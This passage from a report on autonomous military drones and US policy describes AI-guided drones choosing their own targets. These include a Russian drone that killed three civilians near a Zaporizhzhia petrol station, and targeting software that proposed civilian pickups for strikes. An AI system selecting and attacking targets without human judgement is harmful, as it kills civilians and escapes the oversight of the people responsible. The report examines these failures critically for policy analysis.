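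In a Swedish test the same month, a drone chose its own target. Amir (2026) notes in the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the article, describes the test. BAE Systems' ALMA drone, with software from Scaleout, flew over a snowy test range and detected several objects. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge.

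People had set the mission's limits and pressed the start button. A pilot was on the loop, standing by but never intervening. The link stayed up throughout, so the flight didn't test what would happen without it. BAE's press release about the event does not mention the strike. A test range also has none of the civilian vehicles that make ranking dangerous. The test is reasonable evidence that a small drone can choose among military vehicles, but it gives little indication of how often it would choose correctly.

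Russia's V2U goes further, at least in design. Ukraine's military intelligence service examined the wreckage of V2Us in 2025 and reported that the drones could use AI to search for and select targets. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the V2U "fully autonomous". But the paper is inconsistent about whether Russia has fielded full autonomy. It says that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish on the drone itself, though Russia has come closest, and later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Wreckage can show that a drone was able to choose a target, but it is weaker evidence that the drone did so on a particular flight.

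Investigators have linked another Russian drone, the Molniya, to an explosion on 6 July 2026 near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed three people, the youngest a 19-year-old student. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone to that station, where its software was supposed to pick out propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a nearby building. Bondar calls this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians.

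Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation behind these reports. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting. Ukrainian officials said that the computer in the drone that killed three people was unencrypted, and that its code showed which kinds of object it had been trained to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the attack, but the article does not show that drone's wreckage. All the technical findings come from the Ukrainian side. Still, the missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody could have stopped the drone. People chose to send it to the petrol station, where civilians were likely to be.

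The Ukrainian test of a "Terminator mode" gave drones the most freedom and has the weakest evidence. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, described it to New Scientist in June 2026. Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front, cut their communications and searched for targets by themselves. They were to attack anything they found in a set area.

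The test may well have happened, but nobody has published video of the attack. Piloted drones flew over afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), and people inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them. Artillery or another drone could also have killed them in such a heavily contested area. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says the manufacturer "confirmed" the deaths, but the manufacturer is also the source of the claim, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to relax its rule against autonomous targeting in the final stage, so he has an interest in showing that it can work. In Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), he stresses that it was only a test.

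These cases are exceptions. Meduza reports that both sides have used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto targets that an operator had already chosen. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Manson that drones with its technology had made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, and that software had helped identify the target in hundreds of them. He said a human commander always checks such a target first. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces could not comment on the figures.

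### How many drones one person can supervise

Bondar and Mande count three to six people for each strike by a single first-person-view drone: a pilot, someone to watch the sensors and electronic warfare, an engineer and a commander. Armies want to reverse that ratio. A standard estimate of how many drones one person can handle comes from the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who called it fan-out:

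drones per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone can work usefully without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. If the neglect time is 90 seconds and the interaction time is 15, one operator can handle 90 ÷ 15 + 1 = 7 drones. Each drone's cycle lasts 105 seconds, which is exactly enough time for seven 15-second interactions.

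This works only if the drones' requests never overlap. If all seven need a decision at once, the operator reaches the last one after 90 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 126 metres, so the picture that prompted the request is out of date.

Even without such a coincidence, requests bunch together. The table uses a standard queueing model in which neglect and interaction times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with means of 90 and 15 seconds.

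| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before the operator responds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 2 s |
| 4 | 53% | 8 s |
| 7 | 81% | 24 s |
| 10 | 96% | 52 s |

With seven drones, the operator is idle for almost a fifth of the time, yet a drone waits 24 seconds on average for the operator. A scout drone can hover that long, using some battery, but an attack drone circling over defenders may not survive the wait, so the operator has a reason to hurry.

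Coordinated attacks bunch decisions together more than chance does, because commanders usually want all the drones to arrive at once, as the Hornets did in Shield AI's test in Oklahoma. The better the drones coordinate, the more likely they are to need decisions in the same few seconds.

Interaction time also depends on the question the operator has to answer. Fifteen seconds might be enough to send a drone to another floor. In the video that Project Maven's team used, an analyst took 40 seconds just to spot a shepherd. If each decision takes 40 seconds, fan-out falls to 90 ÷ 40 + 1 = 3.25, or three drones. If the operator needs two minutes to call a neighbouring unit and ask whether it has anyone in the building, fan-out is 1.75, and the operator can manage only one drone. A claim that one soldier can control 30 drones therefore means very little unless we know what kind of decision the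 soldier has to make.

DARPA's OFFSET programme provides some of the best field evidence on how well one person can supervise a swarm. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) used an algorithm to estimate the overall workload of the person commanding their team's swarm in the final exercise, based on five components of workload. The estimates often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. The researchers conclude that one person can deploy 100 robots on realistic missions.

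That is a real achievement, and it answers the sceptics who thought so many vehicles would overwhelm anyone. But the commander mostly gave tasks to groups of vehicles, and printed markers stood in for people, so nobody had to judge repeatedly whether a person in a doorway was a fighter. The result doesn't show that one person can approve strikes by 100 drones, especially since overload was frequent, and an overloaded supervisor is likely to miss something.

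### Whether people catch the software's mistakes

Human approval has clearly worked at least once. In a Swarm Forge trial in June 2026, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some of them proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups, which were civilian and parked outside the area of operations, and human commanders rejected the targets. The official who described this to Manson thought the software had fallen back on earlier training, in which it had learned to identify white Toyota Hilux trucks in the desert.

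These errors were fairly easy to catch. The commanders knew they were being tested on their ability to catch them, and the trucks' location alone was a reason to refuse. The official did not say how many proposals the commanders reviewed or whether they wrongly approved any others.

In combat, people have more reason to trust the machine. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed and that the Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The battery's crew had about a minute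 to decide whether to fire, and their training had not prepared them well for false alarms.

Two days later, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto the aircraft, though nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, after the system again misidentified an aircraft as a missile.

*Patriot System Performance* (2005), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators were "trained to trust the system's software". This made sense against a heavy missile attack, when many people could die if the response was slow. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that campaign, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, even a very low rate of false alarms was likely to get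 someone killed.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, some with advice from an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and the way the AI was described also affected how much they relied on it.

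The participants were members of the public and were not under fire, so the size of the effect may differ among soldiers. The pattern is still worrying for an army that issues drones quickly, because a short course could teach soldiers just enough to replace healthy distrust of the software with too much trust.

In the earlier example of a building with 20 people, the classifier raised 1.8 false alarms on average. An operator who rejects nine in ten of them lets 0.18 through, while one who is tired or rushed and rejects only three in ten lets 1.26 through. In either case, a report could truthfully say that a person was in the loop and approved every strike.

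An army could measure this difference by slipping known false targets into training exercises, at a rate the operators don't know, and recording what share the operators reject as the number of drones rises. It should also count the correct targets they reject, because otherwise an operator who refuses everything would get a perfect score. A unit could then set its own limit on drones per operator based on where performance starts to fall.

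### Turning spoken orders into swarm tasks

Operators would have more time to check targets if they spent less time navigating menus. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) launched a $100 million prize challenge with the Navy and the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group to develop an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for many kinds of unmanned vehicle (DIU, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the warfare group, wants people to command machines in plain language by stating the effects they want, the constraints, the timing and the priorities.

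On 19 November the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). A Navy SEAL who works on the project said it puts the operator at the centre and cuts workload. The Pentagon will publish the results when the challenge ends, so there are no public figures yet for either claim.

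In such a system, an order typically goes through these steps:

1. The software converts speech to text.
2. A language model turns the text into a structured task: an area, an object to look for, permitted actions, limits and a deadline.
3. The software repeats the task to the operator, ideally with the area drawn on a map.
4. The operator confirms or corrects it.
5. A planner divides the task among the vehicles, using methods such as the auctions described earlier.
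6. The software reports progress and asks for any decision it can't make itself.

Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes research on a similar arrangement for underwater vehicles, in which a person gives general guidance to one supervisory program, which creates the tasks, assigns the roles and coordinates the team. Vinnova, Sweden's state innovation agency, reports in *Sweden Dynamics Aurora Swarm* that a project it funded lets one operator plan for and monitor several drones while they search for, identify, prioritise and track objects.

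Most of the risk is in the second step. An order such as "cover the back door" could mean watch it, block it or shoot at anyone who comes out. Soldiers in a squad can tell which is meant from their training and what they have just seen, but the software must interpret the order from the words, the map and its developers' rules. If it misinterprets the order, every drone in the group receives the same wrong instruction.

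Having the software read the order back should catch many of these errors, but only if it describes what the drones will do. For example, "Two drones will watch the back door and report anyone leaving. No weapons" makes the plan clear, while "Covering back door, confirm?" just repeats the ambiguous order. A safe design would also require the operator to separately confirm any spoken order that widens the permission to use force.

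In a promotional video of Scout AI's Fury software, described by NextGenDefense, a single order covered every step from finding the target to assessing the strike. The system confirmed the order, moved ground vehicles into hidden positions, and launched drones from them to look for the target. One drone attacked while another watched and produced a report. The video gives no failure rate. If the operator's only decision comes at the beginning, a faster and more natural way to give orders doesn't improve supervision of the strike.

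Bondar and Mande argue that the decision to kill can be made in software like this. A program on a server might assign the targets, while each drone only flies to the coordinates it receives, as a guided missile does. Someone who inspected only the drones would then find no autonomous weapon.

### Approving each strike or approving in advance

The main argument for having a person approve each strike is that the facts that make it lawful can change until the last moment. A fighter can surrender, or a family can walk into the yard. A person who checks the scene just before the strike can account for these changes. Mako points out that the law of war requires human judgement about who is a legitimate target, harm to civilians and precautions. Approval also leaves a record of who decided and what they saw, whereas a drone without a link may leave no operator's log or video for investigators.

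Many people also object to a machine deciding to kill, however accurate it is. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called weapons that do this politically unacceptable and morally repugnant. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons that operate without human involvement, while some experts argue that these weapons are safer.

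Supporters of advance approval reply that approving each strike is often impossible in the places where armies need drones most. Bondar and Mande call the link to the operator the shared weakness of today's unmanned systems, because jamming, terrain or distance can break it. An army that requires approval over that link loses its drones to jamming and may have to send soldiers instead. They also argue that an army that waits will fall behind one that learns from every engagement, and recommend experiments in US-controlled training areas.

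Judging by the Patriot cases, last-second approval may be a weaker safeguard than it seems. An operator with 15 seconds and a blurred picture has little basis for disagreeing with the software, whereas a commander who approves the use of force in an area the day before can study maps, ask about civilians and take legal advice. Armies already accept some weapons that need only this advance approval. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, searches for radar emissions and attacks their source without a person approving the individual target.

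But radars are unusually easy targets to define. Their signal identifies them, and few civilians stand next to an air defence radar. Zaporizhzhia shows how badly the method can go when people approve the wrong place. Someone chose the area and the type of target in advance, and both were civilian. The drone also hit something else, but sending it to a petrol station would have been unsafe even if it had recognised propane tanks perfectly.

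Advance approval also gets less reliable with time. If on average one civilian enters an area every 30 minutes, at random, the chance that at least one has entered after t minutes is:

P = 1 − e^(−t/30)

That figure is 3 per cent after one minute and 49 per cent after 20 minutes. So approving a drone that strikes within a minute is very different from approving one that circles for 20 minutes, even if the area and target type are the same. A smaller area lowers the rate at which people enter it. Software can enforce limits on area and time using a map and a clock. In the June trial, a firm boundary would have ruled out the Chevrolets before any commander had to look at them.

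Limits like these work best for objects that civilians don't use, in places they have left. A drone could reasonably attack a belt of wire or mines, as at Fort Polk, under advance approval if the area is small, the approval expires quickly and someone has just checked for people nearby. A drone that chooses among people inside a building should need approval for each strike, because the software has to judge who is a fighter, which is what it does worst, and residents can appear in any doorway. If the walls block the link, the drone should keep mapping and leave the decision to someone who can see the room.

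## The rules and approvals that govern fielding

An army that uses armed drones must follow the law of war, which applies to every attack, and national policies, which require tests and approvals before a weapon reaches troops. The main policy in the United States is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). US policy doesn't require a person to approve each strike, even inside a building.

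### What the law of war requires

The central rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts its basic principles on attacks as binding.

Under the principle of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. The protocol requires them to presume that a person is a civilian if they are in doubt. It also protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

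Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. There is no legal formula for weighing one against the other. But because the rule concerns expected harm, a commander has to allow for people the drone may have missed. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a weapons store in a building of a kind that holds four civilians on average. A scout drone looks into every room and reports nobody. If its software detects 90 per cent of people, the commander should still expect 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 civilians inside. If smoke reduces the detection rate to 35 per cent, the figure rises to 4 × 0.65 = 2.6. These figures assume that the number of civilians follows a Poisson distribution and that the software misses each person independently.

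The third principle is precaution. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A drone that can hover and look again makes more checking feasible, but calling off an attack is harder once the drone is out of contact.

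Article 36 of the protocol requires a country that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The US directive requires similar legal reviews of new and modified weapons. To review software that recognises targets, lawyers need its error rates in the kind of place where soldiers will use it. A drone that reliably finds tanks in an open desert could be lawful there but unfit for choosing targets in an apartment block.

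### How Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised weapons, which an operator can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, although its software may find possible targets, track them and steer the weapon on its final approach.

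A specific target group is something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a model of tank. If an operator tells a drone to attack any tank of a certain model it finds, the drone is acting as an autonomous weapon, even though a person chose the model.

The definitions would probably apply as follows if the US military wanted to field these systems:

| System | Category | Senior review needed? |
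|---|---|---|
| Nova 2, an unarmed indoor scout | Outside the directive | No |
| Attack drone that follows a target its operator picked, as at Fort Polk | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Lanius, if its software can't attack without approval | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against missiles | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, because of an exemption for local defence |
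| Sweden's ALMA test drone, which chose among vehicles while a pilot stood by | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| The drone sent to find propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia | Autonomous | Yes |

The category can also depend on what the military intends. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Here, a software setting and a standing order may be all that keeps the weapon semi-autonomous. Under the directive, commanders must get senior approval before they modify or use a weapon in a way that requires it.

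### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon. Human judgement can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control.

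There are good reasons for this flexibility. A crew defending a ship against a volley of missiles can't study each one, and requiring it to would get sailors killed. But the flexibility also makes the rule hard to break. A commander who approves an area and a target type the day before has exercised some kind of judgement, and the directive doesn't forbid relying on that approval for a drone that picks out people in an apartment block.

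The directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without further human input. Michael Horowitz, who led its 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, for example, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

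The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed such weapons. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the country has authorised the deployment of offensive ones.

### Testing, senior review and exemptions

Every weapon the directive covers must be tested realistically against adversaries who adapt, whichever purchasing route the Pentagon uses. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. A drone that has lost its link can't get that input, so it must break off.

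Developers must also test later software changes to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" and a risk of unintended attacks reduced to "acceptable levels", but it sets no maximum failure rate. The officials who approve the weapon therefore decide whether 30 flights without a failure are enough or 3,000 are needed, and the test office that should advise them has lost much of its staff.

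Autonomous weapons normally need two further approvals, each from three senior officials:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, check the design. They look at whether it allows for human judgement, stays within limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to people who are not targets. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review.
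2. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The three officials then check the test results, the operators' training, the controls for switching functions on and off, and the final legal review. They also verify that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

A substantial change to the algorithm, target set or operating environment requires a new review. The definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so a trial such as Swarm Forge doesn't need the second approval.

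Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review: semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode; supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks; supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles; and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. Both kinds of supervised weapon may select only objects, not people, as targets.

The exemption for defence is reasonable because incoming missiles leave so little time to respond, but it covers a kind of weapon that has made some of the best-documented fatal errors. The Patriots that killed three British and American airmen in 2003 were defending against missiles, and their software can mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile. Exempt weapons still have to pass the directive's tests and a legal review.

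The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any such waiver. Until the end of 2029, an earlier act also requires a yearly report to the defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### An unarmed scout's mistake

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, whether people steer them or software does. The following case shows how much that can leave out.

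1. An unarmed scout drone searches an apartment block that holds 20 people, 2 of them armed. Its software labels a man with a broom as armed and marks his room on the map.
2. The scout flies on. An officer outside sees the label, the position and one dark picture.
3. The officer orders a strike. The operator of an attack drone selects the window of the marked room, and terminal guidance flies the last stretch.
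4. The attack drone hits the right window and kills the man.

The attack drone is semi-autonomous, so it has passed its tests and legal review, and it did what its operator told it. An investigator who looked only at the weapon and the approval would find nothing wrong. The error came from the scout, which the directive doesn't cover. In the earlier example of such a building, about half the classifier's alarms were wrong.

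Whether the officer broke the law depends on what they knew and what they could still have checked. If they knew that about half of these alarms are false, a single label and a dark picture were not enough to verify the target, and they should have sent the scout back for another look. If nobody had measured the error rate, the officer could not soundly judge how far to trust the label. That is the best argument for testing the scout's recognition software as strictly as a weapon's.

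The exclusion is also inconsistent. The directive lists identifying possible targets and pointing them out to operators as functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. It therefore covers recognition software on an armed drone but not the same software on an unarmed one, unless officials treat the unarmed drone as part of a larger weapon system. Arming reconnaissance drones, as Colonel Bell wants, would bring them under the directive without changing how often their software mistakes an object such as a broom for a rifle.

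Errors of this kind already kill people. NOTUS reports that early in the 2026 war in Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that had been labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The report doesn't show that AI or a drone caused the error, but the case shows that a weapon can work as designed and still kill the wrong people if the target information is wrong.

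### Two proposals for new definitions

In the CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande propose that the term "autonomous weapon system" include any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is in a munition or in the software that commands one. Under this definition, a program on a server that picks targets for drones would itself need testing and senior review.

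Bondar and Mande describe the scope of their proposal in two ways, which lead to different results for the scout. Their proposed definition excludes the scout because a person approved the strike. But they also write that the directive would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include the scout and perhaps software that supplies maps or schedules flights. Three senior officials could not review all of these systems, and a review that covers everything would probably become a formality.

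Just Security's article proposes a smaller change, in which the Pentagon would specify how tightly an operator must define a specific target group and decide where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps fit in the existing categories. In its main example, a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It isn't clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

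A tank moving at 20 kilometres an hour travels 6.7 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres. The drones would have to decide which vehicles in that area belonged to the original formation, and the operator's choice would have little effect on which ones they selected. Under a reasonable rule, the approval would expire once the drones can no longer match each vehicle to one the operator saw.

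Neither proposal deals properly with the scout. A more direct solution would be to apply the directive's testing rules to any software that identifies people or objects for attack, whether or not its drone is armed. Senior review could still apply only to systems that attack without approval. This would require more testing, but it would exempt most mapping and navigation software.

### The update ordered in June 2026

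On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum calls for adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers to deployment. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and states that commanders remain accountable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties.

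The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules. By law, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain the change, so members of Congress may learn of a revision before the public does.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the short deadline in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond to such an accident by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. An adversary would then have a reason to cause an accident by deceiving a drone that the Pentagon had fielded too early. Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian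 harm.

Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he and his colleagues had written the 2023 version to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Soldiers have a strong interest in weapons that don't turn on them, but that interest protects foreign civilians less well. Even Horowitz thought Congress could usefully put human judgement into law.

### What Congress may write into law

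A defence secretary can rewrite a directive, but only Congress can change a statute. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put detailed rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill, while also urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would make the directive's review process law and require that autonomous weapons:

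- let human operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- give operators enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the targets they selected and the logic they used
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

The draft would also forbid the use of AI to decide on launching or detonating a nuclear weapon.

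If it covered the scout, the record-keeping rule would help most with problems like the scout's mistake, because investigators could see what the software reported and why. The manual-control rule is harder to apply, because nobody can take control of a drone behind three concrete walls. A strict reading would keep autonomous attack drones out of the places where armies most want them. A looser reading would accept a drone that breaks off its attack when it loses contact.

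House and Senate leaders released text for the final bill on 8 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes its version as negotiated language, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers had not settled everything.

It is not yet clear which of the committee's June requirements survived. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), no section heading in the titles on procurement and research mentions human judgement over the use of force, though the requirements could be in another title. One section deals with the availability of the test office's annual reports, which the office had removed from its website by July. Another requires a plan and report on "drone-centric reconnaissance and security formations", and a third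 sets up test and training corridors for small drones.

Supporters of stricter rules were still pressing their case in October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called for strong safeguards in the bill.

### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's

A company that sells AI to the military can set its own limits. In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the company's refusal to let its AI model, Claude, be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence.

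The Pentagon wanted a contract with Anthropic that allowed any lawful use. It argued that the law and the chain of command already limit what soldiers may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. It then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

Independent tests could settle Anthropic's argument about reliability for a given model and task. The Pentagon's argument is strongest where a supplier could switch off software that soldiers already rely on. It is weaker against a company that states its limits before signing, because the military can then buy from someone else.

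NSPM-11 later adopted the Pentagon's position. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Bondar and Mande also want the military to own the software that coordinates its drones, so that a chief executive can't take it away.

Even if Anthropic had won the argument, its limits would not have kept Claude out of targeting, because a ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that proposes targets for people to approve. The directive has the same gap. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

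### New targeting doctrine and a new command

Life.ru, a Russian news site with state funding, summarised a Bloomberg report in June 2026 as saying that the Pentagon has also revised its doctrine on how staffs choose targets and will give AI a larger role. The summary is thin evidence and doesn't establish whether the doctrine changes who approves a strike. If staffs rely more on AI to propose targets, the accuracy of that software will matter more, even if a person still approves every attack.

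On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. Each service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the Senate committee had already proposed a similar command in June, led by a four-star general.

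*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets a timetable for the command. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach initial capability by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if legislation doesn't come.

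The directive applies to combatant commands, so it would cover the new one. The risk is that the planned command would help acquire drones as well as operate them, and its mission statement is about building them quickly and cheaply. The under secretaries and the vice chairman who carry out senior reviews are outside the command, and its combined roles make their independence more important.

### Ukraine, Britain and China

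Ukraine restricts autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker behind the reported "Terminator mode" test, wants the government to relax that rule, and jamming gives Ukraine a strong reason to do so. Relaxing it for tanks and artillery would be much less dangerous than relaxing it for people, because a tank remains a military object in almost any situation, while a person who surrenders is no longer a lawful target.

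Britain said in 2022 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That phrase is about as flexible as the American one and could allow swarms like those the British Army tested on Salisbury Plain. In the UN talks, Britain has argued that existing law is sufficient if countries apply it properly.

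China has called for a ban on a narrow class of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, works without human intervention throughout its mission, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond human expectations. A weapon seems to need all five features to be banned, so a drone with a working abort command would fall outside the ban even if it chose its own targets. China could therefore support such a ban and still build most of the weapons that worry other countries.

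### A treaty or national rules

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and a formal group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. The group was due to present proposed elements of an instrument to the convention's review conference in November 2026, but countries had not agreed beforehand whether the instrument would be legally binding. The UN had set 2026 as its target for a binding treaty. Countries still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is when Just Security's article appeared in July.

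About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning those that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict well enough, and limiting the rest by type of target, area and duration. The United States opposes a ban and has instead promoted a non-binding declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 countries had endorsed by November 2024.

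The best argument for a treaty is that national rules bind only the country that makes them. The US Directive 3000.09 does not protect people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia from another country's drones. A treaty would also reduce the pressure on each army to drop its restrictions because an enemy has none, at least if the enemy joins and complies.

Opponents of a new treaty argue that deliberately attacking civilians is already a war crime, and that a government that ignores existing law would ignore a new treaty too. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a software update can let a drone that used to wait for approval attack without it. The US government adds that automated targeting can hit military objects more accurately and with less harm to civilians. That is possible in principle, but the public record from Project Maven doesn't show that it has happened.

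Checking is difficult but partly possible. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned something from the drones' missing antennas, and they would learn much more from records of how a weapon selected its targets. A treaty could require countries to keep those records.

A treaty is best suited to a rule that won't change with the next software release, such as a ban on letting machines choose which people to kill. National testers have to measure how often a particular version of a detector mistakes a broom for a rifle in smoke, since a treaty can't establish this. They have to do so for armed drones and for the unarmed scouts whose reports lead to strikes.

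## How autonomous drones could start or widen a conflict

A drone can cause a crisis between governments even if it is unarmed and hurts nobody, but weapons tests and legal reviews deal mainly with the people a drone might wrongly kill. A conflict escalates when it becomes more violent or spreads to new places. Governments sometimes choose to escalate, but they can also do so unintentionally, when a drone strays over a border or when one side takes a step it considers modest and the other treats it as an attack.

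### More missions because nobody is on board

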